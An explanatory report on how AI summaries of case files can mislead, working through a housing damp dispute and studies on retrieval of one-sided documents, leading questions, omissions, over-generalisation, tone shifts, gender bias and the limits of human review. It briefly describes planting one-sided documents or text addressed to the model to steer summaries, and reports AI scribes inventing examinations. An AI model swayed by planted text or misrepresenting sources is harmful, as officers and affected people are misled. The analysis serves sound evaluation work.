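Some tools search a large collection and pass only the highest-ranking passages to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A reviewer who compares the summary with only those passages is checking it against what the tool selected, so if the search missed a tenant's text message, the reviewer won't see it either.

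Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, studied the effect of adding true but one-sided documents to the collection. For 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, they added documents that all argued for one side. Two people examined 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that each made verifiable claims, supported by its sources, in favour of a single position. Checking for false statements would therefore not have removed them.

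For each question, the system retrieved five documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a short answer. A second model scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if neutral. An average of +0.373 means supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 in every 100. The table gives the averages when the added documents made up 18.9% of the documents on a topic, with and without two attempted corrections.

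| What the model received | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five documents and an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Two documents for, two against and one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The answers shifted in whichever direction the added documents leaned, so the model's own opinions cannot explain the shift. Four models from other companies showed the same pattern. Added documents can have this large an effect at 18.9% of the collection because the model reads only five documents, and most of those five can be added ones. Yang and colleagues tested answers to questions, but a summary of retrieved documents also depends on which documents are retrieved.

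Standard tests would miss this problem. Yang and colleagues explain that these tests measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved documents, so an answer that accurately repeats one side's case can score well.

People may add documents to a file as a deliberate attack. They can also plant text that addresses the model directly to steer its output. Anyone who can add to a file therefore has some influence over the summary, which matters when the contributors are opponents in a dispute.

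Output does not always follow the mix of documents so closely. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that retrieval increased social bias in models' answers, but not in proportion to the share of stereotyped documents. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers slanted the text that a fact-checking system used to search for evidence on 500 claims. The system retrieved substantially different documents, but its verdicts changed little, perhaps because many different documents lead to the same verdict on a factual claim. In the housing file, however, only one page records the message of 3 February, so no other page can supply that information.

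### How the user words the request

The officer could ask the tool to "summarise the tenant's failure to allow access" or to "summarise what the file shows about missed visits". The first wording implies that the tenant was to blame, although the landlord's log gives no reason for the missed visit on 14 May. A model that works from that premise will select facts that fit it.

*FramingQA* (2026), a set of test questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, is designed to measure this effect. Each question comes in versions that name either the right answer or a wrong one. The researchers distinguish the effect, in which a model reasons from a false assumption in the question, from a model's tendency to give in to social pressure.

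Helpful documents do not reliably correct for a misleading question. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions from retrieved documents. They were most often right when the question's wording agreed with the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it suggested a wrong answer. That order held for every model and dataset, and misleading wording often led to wrong answers even when the documents were helpful.

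The effect is stronger when the user takes sides more openly. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that telling a model to support a view steered it strongly, while implying the view had a much weaker effect. The researchers expect most real requests to fall between these two cases. All three studies concern answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in summaries.

A reviewer can easily overlook the request because it appears in neither the source nor the summary. Officers who wrote the request may share its assumption. The hidden system prompt can also contain an assumption. For example, an instruction to list breaches of the tenancy agreement would draw attention to the tenant's conduct and away from the landlord's.

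### Do human summarisers do any better?

An officer who summarised the housing file by hand would also start with 30 pages from the landlord. Zhang and colleagues applied their fairness test to summaries written by people and found that these often failed too.

Human editing can even add slant. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. Stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones, a net increase of about 1,700 sections. The researchers used a program that searches for listed words, so some of the added terms may have been used innocently.

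This is a good reply to anyone who expects that going back to human summaries would remove the slant, but it does little to defend human review, because the reviewer is another person reading the same one-sided file.

One advantage of writing a summary by hand is that the officer has to go through the file. They may notice how much of it came from the landlord, or phone the tenant to ask what happened on 14 May. Slant also varies from officer to officer, whereas one tool with one system prompt can slant thousands of cases the same way. But a council can correct a system prompt in an afternoon, while changing the habits of 20 officers takes longer.

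### What helps

Asking a model to be fair seems to do less to correct slant than changing the material it receives. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, balancing the documents corrected more than the instruction did. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found that five models summarising European Parliament debates tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate, and that an instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not help.

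Summarising each speech separately reduced this bias, but differences between political parties and between languages remained. The model first condensed every speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combined the results. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier research where summarising in stages helped with scientific papers but made other summaries worse. They suggest that the method works when the divisions reflect the structure of the material.

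The obvious way to divide the housing file is by party. The tool could summarise the landlord's 30 pages and the tenant's ten separately, under the same headings: cause of the damp, first report, access for repairs. Under "first report", the officer would then see the landlord's "April" next to the tenant's "3 February", which makes it less important to give the two parties equal space.

Grouping documents by party requires a record of where each one came from. For the contractor's report, the record includes who wrote it, when, and who paid for it. For an interview, it includes who interpreted and the question before each answer. For a consultation response, it includes whether the text matches a campaign letter.

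These records can also improve the summary. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, gave models sets of product reviews and political tweets, some evenly split and others divided 75 to 25, the same ratio as the pages in the housing file. The summaries often stayed closer to the source's proportions when the prompt told the model to count the opinions on each side first, especially if it also told the model to reason step by step. Results varied by model, and the smallest one sometimes skipped the counting. Prompts that supplied the true counts worked best, but an organisation has those counts only if it recorded who said what. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may count more reliably.

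Provenance should also appear in the summary, where the officer can see it. The housing summary could begin with a note like this:

> The file contains 30 pages from the landlord, including a report by a contractor he hired, and 10 pages from the tenant. It includes no independent inspection of the gutter and gives no reason for the missed visit on 14 May. The request is, "Summarise the evidence on the cause of the damp and when the landlord knew about it."

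The sentence about what the file lacks may be the most useful, because no method of balancing can supply a document that nobody submitted. When Yang and colleagues' system cannot find enough documents on one side, it fills the remaining places with whatever ranks highest. A tool is also unlikely to flag a missing gutter inspection unless someone has specified that a damp case normally needs one. A council could list the documents expected for each common type of case and have the tool report which are missing. The officer could then send someone to look at the gutter before deciding.

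## What the tool itself leaves out, invents and re-weights

The summary can mislead even if the council has completed the housing file and labelled every document with who supplied it, and the officer has worded the request neutrally. This is because the tool has to select facts and reword them.

To measure the distortions the tool itself introduces, most researchers compare a summary with its source text. Others change one detail in the source, such as a person's gender, and look for changes in the summary that this detail cannot justify.

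### Seven faults

A tool could introduce any of these faults into the housing summary:

| Fault | What the file contains | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The tenant told the landlord about the gutter. | The contractor told the landlord about the gutter. |
| Wrong number | The landlord offered three appointments. | The landlord offered five appointments. |
| Dropped qualifier | Condensation was probably the cause. | Condensation was the cause. |
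| Invented cause | The visit on 14 May did not take place. | The visit on 14 May did not take place because the tenant was out. |
| Over-generalisation | The contractor saw laundry drying in the bedroom on the day of his inspection. | The tenant dries laundry in the bedroom. |
| Omission | The tenant reported the gutter on 3 February. | (nothing) |
| Changed tone | "Please could you look at the gutter?" | The tenant demanded repairs to the gutter. |

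Wrong entities, wrong numbers and invented causes are unsupported claims, and a changed tone is a form of slant. Over-generalisations are harder to classify, because nearly every word in them comes from the file. The contractor saw laundry in the bedroom on one day, and the summary describes this as a habit.

Inventions can be more elaborate than a wrong name or number. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) discusses three commercial AI scribes, tools that draft a clinical note from a medical consultation. Two of them included a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, rewriting what the patient said as the doctor's examination findings.

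### Fault rates in clinical summaries

The most recent counts come from medicine. In *One note in three* (2026), the audit that uncovered the telephone examinations, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes and collected 565 notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied the real ones. The largest group of failures was missing or wrongly recorded allergies and medication.

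These figures depend heavily on what counts as a fault. The researchers began with 5,898 possible faults, but a verification panel upheld only 618, many of which were repeats. Counting all the faults that one correction would fix as a single error leaves about 265 distinct errors, while another way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529. The researchers could not record a version number for any of the products, so a buyer cannot tell whether the results apply to the version now on sale.

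Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Of those summaries, 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

Lin and colleagues also tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since superseded. It summarised 25 hospital stays. A program then ranked sentences from the patients' notes that each summary seemed to have missed, and two clinicians reviewed the top ten for each stay. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions.

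That is far more than in the review of 147 chart summaries described earlier, where clinicians flagged about one omission for every three summaries. The records and tools were different, but the method probably matters too, because it is easier to recognise an omission in a list of candidates than to think of it unprompted. Requiring both clinicians to agree would also have lowered the 5.6.

Running the tool again may not expose an error. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports an experiment in which models as recent as GPT-5.4 summarised invented financial texts full of easily confused names, ten times each. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, a program that scores overall similarity rated all ten summaries as having the same meaning, though it may not have detected a difference in a single figure. Still, an officer who gets the same answer twice has learned little about whether it is right.

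### Over-generalised summaries of scientific papers

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models make findings sound broader than they are. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and of 100 full medical articles. The six newest models summarised only the medical abstracts, and a few models also summarised the full articles.

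They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- It described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It stated a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

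The table shows what share of medical abstracts, and of their summaries, had a generalised conclusion. Some models also received a prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
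| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but that number is an odds ratio. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 89% is odds of about 8 to 1. The share of texts with a generalised conclusion rose from 20% of the abstracts to 89% of the summaries, which is still a large increase, by a factor of about four and a half.

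One study recommends Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is less reassuring than it sounds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the difference only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064). The model broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed only two, so the changes were clearly not random.

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how readily the program picks less likely words, did help. At zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Ordinary chatbot users can rarely change this setting, but an organisation that builds its own tool usually can.

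The test measures the form of a sentence, not whether the broader claim is justified. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and a summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The test counts this as an over-generalisation, though few readers would be misled.

A change of tense can matter a great deal in a case file. If an asylum applicant says that his brother lived safely in the capital for six months in 2022, and the tool summarizes this as "his brother lives safely in the capital", the officer may conclude that the applicant could move there too.

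Developers have since replaced all ten models. This is a reason for caution about the exact figures, but not for assuming the problem has gone away. In each of the three model families with several versions, newer models mostly generalised more, except for ChatGPT-4.5.

### Reviews and interviews that change their tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego studied changes of tone in AI-generated summaries. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, they had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and a summary counted as changing the sentiment if its label differed from its source's.

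The first version of the paper tested four models and found that this happened in 21.86% of cases. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added two newer models and reports an average of 26.42%.

UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5% as the rate for reviews, but that figure is an average across both reviews and interviews. Averaging the models' rates separately gives about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

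The six models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. All have successors, and most were small even when released. The two added later, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, changed the sentiment of interviews in 45.9% and 41.9% of cases, compared with 22% to 26% for the older four.

Many of these changes were mild. Among the original four models, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which can happen when a summary keeps all the facts of an enthusiastic review but loses its tone. One peer reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* pointed out that many texts mix praise and criticism, but the method forces each into a single category.

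Complete reversals were much rarer. The same four models turned negative reviews into positive summaries in 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. The team drew on extreme changes like these for an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading a review.

The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. It shows how much a badly distorted summary can affect a decision, but not how much an ordinary one does. UC San Diego's announcement opens with the claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary, and mentions only later that the researchers picked extreme examples. Peters and Chin-Yee found this kind of over-generalisation in models.

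### Swapping the gender in care records

Comparing one summary with its source reveals the faults described so far. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, examined whether a model describes the same needs differently for men and women, a pattern that such a comparison would miss.

Comparing summaries of real men's and women's records could not answer this, because the men and women may have had different needs and social workers may have described them differently. Rickman therefore created two versions of each record:

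1. He took social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority and kept those of between 200 and 500 words.
2. He removed notes that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. He also removed notes about domestic violence.
3. He had Llama 3 copy each note with its spelling corrected, and then write a second version with the gender swapped. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and "she" became "he".
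4. A program compared the two versions and discarded any pair where the number of sentences, or of words in a sentence, differed for reasons other than gender. This left 617 pairs.
5. Four models summarised both versions at six different length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries.
6. He compared all the summaries about men with all the summaries about women, measuring their sentiment and counting the words they used.

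The two versions of a note differ only in gender, so any consistent difference between the two sets of summaries must come from how the model responds to gender. A difference within a single pair could be due to chance, because models rarely produce the same summary twice.

Rickman tested two models from 2024, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and two from 2019, BART and T5, all of which have since been superseded. Llama 3 showed no significant differences between its summaries of men and women, while Gemma showed the most. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men, and 8% more about mental health. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

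These are extracts from Gemma's summaries of matched notes:

| When the note was about a man | When the note was about a woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |

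A reviewer who checked the woman's summary in the first row would find that she did have health complications after a fall, and would probably approve it. Nothing in her file shows that the tool would have named the illnesses if she had been a man, so a reviewer could check every summary against its file for years without noticing the pattern.

Rickman also checked whether Gemma invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. He searched all the summaries from the four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary mentioned a condition not in the note. The differences were therefore mainly omissions.

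He did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. A 5% difference in health vocabulary may have little effect on most people, and a social worker who visits Mrs Smith can see her condition. But councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that reduces three named illnesses to "complications" could affect how urgent her case looks.

Llama 3's good result may not hold for other material. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia. A council would need to test its own tool on its own notes, which it could do with Rickman's published code. It could swap ethnicity or age in the same way. The method works less well when the swapped detail is relevant to the decision. Changing an asylum applicant's nationality, for example, ought to change the summary, because the danger they face depends on the country.

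### Why tools add these faults

One likely cause is where information appears in the source. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each part. In the published version, about 10% of summaries resembled the beginning noticeably more than the middle. If the tenant's text messages are in the middle of the housing file, the tool may give them less weight just because of their position.

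However, writers often put their main points first, so a good summary may also resemble the beginning of the text. The team argued that every part of an interview was equally relevant, but the editor overseeing the peer review replied that if so, "there would be no point in summarization". Cunningham and colleagues' finding about speeches in the middle of parliamentary debates is better evidence, because each speaker in a debate has a claim to be included in the summary.

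Models also learn from their training text what a summary usually contains, which may not be what the decision requires. Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same clinical details. The models' agreement score was 0.177, barely above chance. With written criteria, two graders reached 0.662, although some of the models and details were different. The prompt "summarise this file" alone gives the model no criteria for judging what is important. Gemma's summaries suggest that training text can also teach a model to associate importance with gender.

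Length limits force any summariser to leave things out. The 5,000 hospital stays in Lin and colleagues' data contain 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. The clinicians' summaries directly stated the content of only about 6% of those sentences. Qualifiers are tempting to cut because a sentence still reads well without "probably" or "over 26 weeks".

But brevity cannot be the whole explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of the full medical articles with the summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by medical experts for other experts. The experts also had to be brief, yet their summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of such a conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Rickman likewise found no sign that the gender gap in sentiment depended on the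 length setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training for helpfulness is part of the reason models drop hedges and limits from summaries. After a model has learned from text, developers refine it using people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer confident answers that apply widely, the model learns to produce them.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Their supporting evidence is that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, generalised less than most of the other new models, but a single model is weak evidence. The explanation also has to account for Claude, which generalised less even though its developer uses human ratings too.

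### Where models match or beat people

Models do well at making texts easier to understand. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with no medical training. Each read three expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot questions and then read a summary it had tailored to those questions. They understood the tailored summaries better and rated them more highly.

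The conversation may explain some of this improvement, since participants had already asked about the topic before they read the summary. They also always read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which readers understood human-written summaries better than AI ones. They also warn that tailoring a summary can introduce hallucinations and reinforce the reader's existing beliefs. Reinforcing beliefs would matter for an officer who already suspects the tenant.

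Models can also improve text that a person has written. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed three versions of research paper abstracts to 69 readers with expertise in machine learning. The original, human-written abstracts scored lower than versions edited by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Abstracts that the model wrote from the full paper scored lowest. In the best-rated version, a person had chosen what to include and the model had only improved the wording.

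Readers could not reliably tell the three versions apart, although they were confident they could. Their ratings also reflect how clear and trustworthy an abstract seemed, rather than whether it matched the paper.

Human summaries are also an imperfect standard for completeness. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the one collection they break down by type, missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Clinicians also dropped qualifiers, for example by recording "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

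Those averages cannot be compared with the 31.3% failure rate for AI scribes, because the researchers counted discrepancies differently in the two studies. A good note may also leave out much of what was said. Even so, an organisation that measures an AI summary only against a clinician's note could mark the tool down for including something the clinician forgot.

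## Which faults a check can find

Some of the seven faults in the housing summary take much more work to find than others. The officer can check the claim that the landlord offered five appointments by opening the landlord's appointment log and counting three. To notice that the summary omits the message of 3 February, the officer has to read as far as page 36 and recognise that the message matters.

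### What the reviewer has to look at

Unsupported claims are the easiest faults to find because they appear in the summary. A summary with ten claims needs ten look-ups, whether the file runs to 40 pages or 400. Some look-ups take longer than others, because the officer can stop as soon as one page supports a claim but has to be fairly sure that no page does before rejecting it. To reject "The tenant cancelled the visit on 14 May", they have to check the letters and text messages as well as the log. A hurried officer may give up and assume that the file supports the claim.

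Finding an omission takes more work the longer the source is, because the missing fact could be on any page. Finding slant in a single summary takes the same reading, but the reviewer must also judge whether the summary gives each point due weight, and two careful officers could disagree about that.

Checking a single file can't reveal slant across groups, which Rickman found in Gemma's summaries of care records. Suppose a tool names the illness in 60% of its summaries about men and 50% of its summaries about women with the same needs. A social worker who reads 20 of each would expect to see the illness named in 12 of the men's summaries and 10 of the women's. But about three times in ten, the illness would by chance be named in at least as many of the women's summaries as the men's. Someone would have to compare several hundred summaries to be confident of the difference, and most reviewers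 see only their own cases.

Language models also find some faults much more easily than others when they review work. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models checked code, documents and scripts under four set-ups. They caught 40% to 50% of factual errors, but only 13% to 20% of the errors in a category labelled "MISS", presumably missing content. These figures don't measure how often people catch such errors, but they suggest that human inattention is not the only reason omissions get through.

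### How many faulty summaries pass

If a share *p* of all summaries is faulty and a reviewer catches a share *s* of the faulty ones, then the share of all summaries that are faulty and still pass is

$$p(1-s).$$

Suppose that a tool produces 1,000 summaries and 90 of them are faulty, the same rate at which specialists rejected summaries in the Home Office's pilot. A reviewer who catches 60% finds 54 of them, and the other 36 pass:

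$$0.09 \times (1-0.60) = 0.036.$$

The catch rate counts a summary as caught if the reviewer identifies it as faulty, even if they miss some of its errors. Suppose that each of the 90 contains two errors, and the reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting each one. They will spot at least one error in 84% of these summaries, so the catch rate will be 84%, but they will spot both in only 36%. If they correct the errors they find and then approve all the summaries, about 58 of the 90 will enter the record with an error still in them.

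A single catch rate also doesn't show which faults the reviewer catches. Suppose instead that 60 of the 90 summaries contain one unsupported claim each and 30 contain one omission each. The reviewer catches 80% of the unsupported claims and 20% of the omissions, or 48 + 6 = 54 faults, which is 60% overall. Of the 36 faulty summaries that pass, 12 have an unsupported claim and 24 have an omission, so omissions rise from a third of the faults before the check to two thirds after it.

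### A second reviewer

An obvious remedy is to have someone else check the summaries that the first reviewer passed. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second also catches 60% of the faults that reach them, and the share that gets past both is

$$0.09 \times 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.0144,$$

or about 14 summaries in 1,000.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a fault that is hard for one person to find is usually hard for the next. If the second reviewer also catches 80% of unsupported claims and 20% of omissions, they miss 2.4 of the 12 remaining unsupported claims and 19.2 of the 24 remaining omissions. About 22 faulty summaries then pass, nearly all with omissions, instead of the 14 expected if misses were independent. The second reviewer catches only 40% of what the first one missed.

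It would help more to give the second person a different job. A weaker reviewer who misses different faults can add more than a stronger one who misses the same faults as the first. Suppose the second person reads the file first, lists what matters, and only then looks at the summary. They catch 70% of omissions but, with less time to check each sentence, only 40% of unsupported claims. Working alone on the original 90 summaries, they would catch 45, fewer than the first reviewer's 54. As a second reviewer, though, they would leave only about 14 faults, 7 unsupported claims and 7 omissions.

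### False alarms

Reviewers also reject sound summaries. If the reviewer flags 10% of the 910 sound summaries, 145 summaries go back for correction, of which 54 are faulty and 91 are false alarms. At 15 minutes each, that is about 36 hours of work, including 23 hours on sound summaries. A second reviewer of the same kind would catch about 14 more faults and raise about 82 more false alarms, or nearly six for every additional fault caught.

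Besides wasting time, a check like this can make a good summary faulty. This happens if an officer searches the letters for a report of the leak, finds none, and deletes the sentence "The tenant reported the gutter on 3 February".

Better detection does not necessarily remove the burden of false flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in which AI flags possible errors and people correct them. One flag in five is false. Raising the AI's detection of detectable errors from 60% to 100% also increased the number of false flags, and the number of jurisdictions that met the error target rose only from 17 to 21. Some kinds of error never trigger a flag, however good the detection is. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases brought the number of jurisdictions to 25, even at the lowest detection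 rate. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same limit would apply to summaries, because a check that detects every unsupported claim would still miss omissions.

### When faults are rare

The calculations so far assume that the catch rate stays the same however many summaries are faulty, but research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target among other items. They missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of trials, and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1%. Researchers call this increase the low-prevalence effect.

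Earlier research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an occasional signal, suggested the same thing. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A summary stays on the screen too, so visual search is the closer comparison.

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other items, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers. If *H* is the share of targets that people report, *F* is the share of false alarms, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then

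$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well someone tells targets from non-targets. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant they are to report a target. The reviewer who catches 60% of faults and flags 10% of sound summaries has a *d′* of about 1.53 and a *c* of about 0.51. If the same reviewer lowered *c* to zero, they would catch 78% of the faults and flag 22% of the sound summaries. In the batch of 1,000, they would catch about 16 more faults and raise about 110 more false alarms, with no change in ability.

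*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Over half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

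Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

How well any of this applies to summaries depends heavily on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. Without feedback, the effect can reverse. In experiments where people sorted items into categories one at a time, they broadened a category as its members became rarer.

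Housing officers are not told right after approving a summary that it was wrong, so the effect could be weaker in an office than in the laboratory. Judging one sentence after another is also more like sorting than searching, so officers might start to flag harmless paraphrases when real errors become rare. Looking for an omission in 40 pages is much more like visual search.

The closest tests using text involve headlines and emails. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a large survey experiment and a replication in which people who had seen mostly true headlines were more likely to accept a false one. In a simulated office job, people handled 300 emails each, and attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. Neither task required people to compare a text with its source.

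*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to reviewing AI output because its participants oversaw an AI agent's work. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task immediately followed an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the researchers call the evidence suggestive, but it would be worrying if a single good summary were enough to make a reviewer less careful.

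Even so, a better tool is usually still safer. Suppose that an update cuts the faulty summaries from 90 in 1,000 to 10, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Six faulty summaries then get past the reviewer instead of 36. If the update only halved the faults to 45, the catch rate would have to fall to 20% for 36 to get through again. However, the reviewer does find fewer faults for the same amount of work, from one in about every 19 summaries before the update to one in every 250 after it. Whether four catches are worth 1,000 reviews depends on what a missed fault does to the affected person.

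Researchers have had limited success in countering the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback. It also raised false alarms, as would happen if people became more willing to report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

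### One verdict for the whole page

Reviewers usually approve or reject a summary as a whole. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary when most of it is right. The strict rule takes the lowest score of any claim, so if 8 of the 10 claims in the housing summary have support, the summary scores 0. Averaging the scores gives 0.8, which seems like a passing score.

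The study used four existing collections of texts that already had one human verdict per summary. Five language models judged every summary sentence against the source. For each summary, the study then calculated the lowest and the average sentence score, and tested which tracked the human verdicts more closely. If people applied the strict rule and the models were accurate enough, the lowest score should track them more closely.

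To test whether the models were accurate enough, the researchers labelled 492 sentences themselves. The best model's labels differed from theirs on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst model's on up to 29%. All the error rates were below the level at which the test would become unreliable.

| Collection | Sentences per summary | Models for which the average fitted better | Human-approved summaries that all five models flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
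|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The last column comes from a manual check of up to 25 flagged summaries in each collection. It shows that people approved some summaries with unsupported sentences, and that at least some of the models' flags were correct.

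The 40% for AggreFact-Other is the most striking figure and probably the least reliable. That collection includes claims and answers as well as summaries, and the researchers could not judge 54% of the sentences they sampled from it, mostly because the software had cut them into fragments. Among the texts they could judge, only 4% mixed supported and unsupported sentences. If nearly every text is either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, averaging cannot explain many of the bad approvals. In HaluEval, many of the confirmed errors were stray website text, which a reader might sensibly ignore.

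The same pattern appeared within sentences. In two other collections, the researchers had a model split each sentence into claims, about five on average. All five judging models agreed that at least one claim was unsupported in 13.9% of the sentences that people had approved in one collection and 9.8% in the other. For example, a reviewer could approve "The landlord offered three appointments in March and supplied a dehumidifier" even though the appointments were in May.

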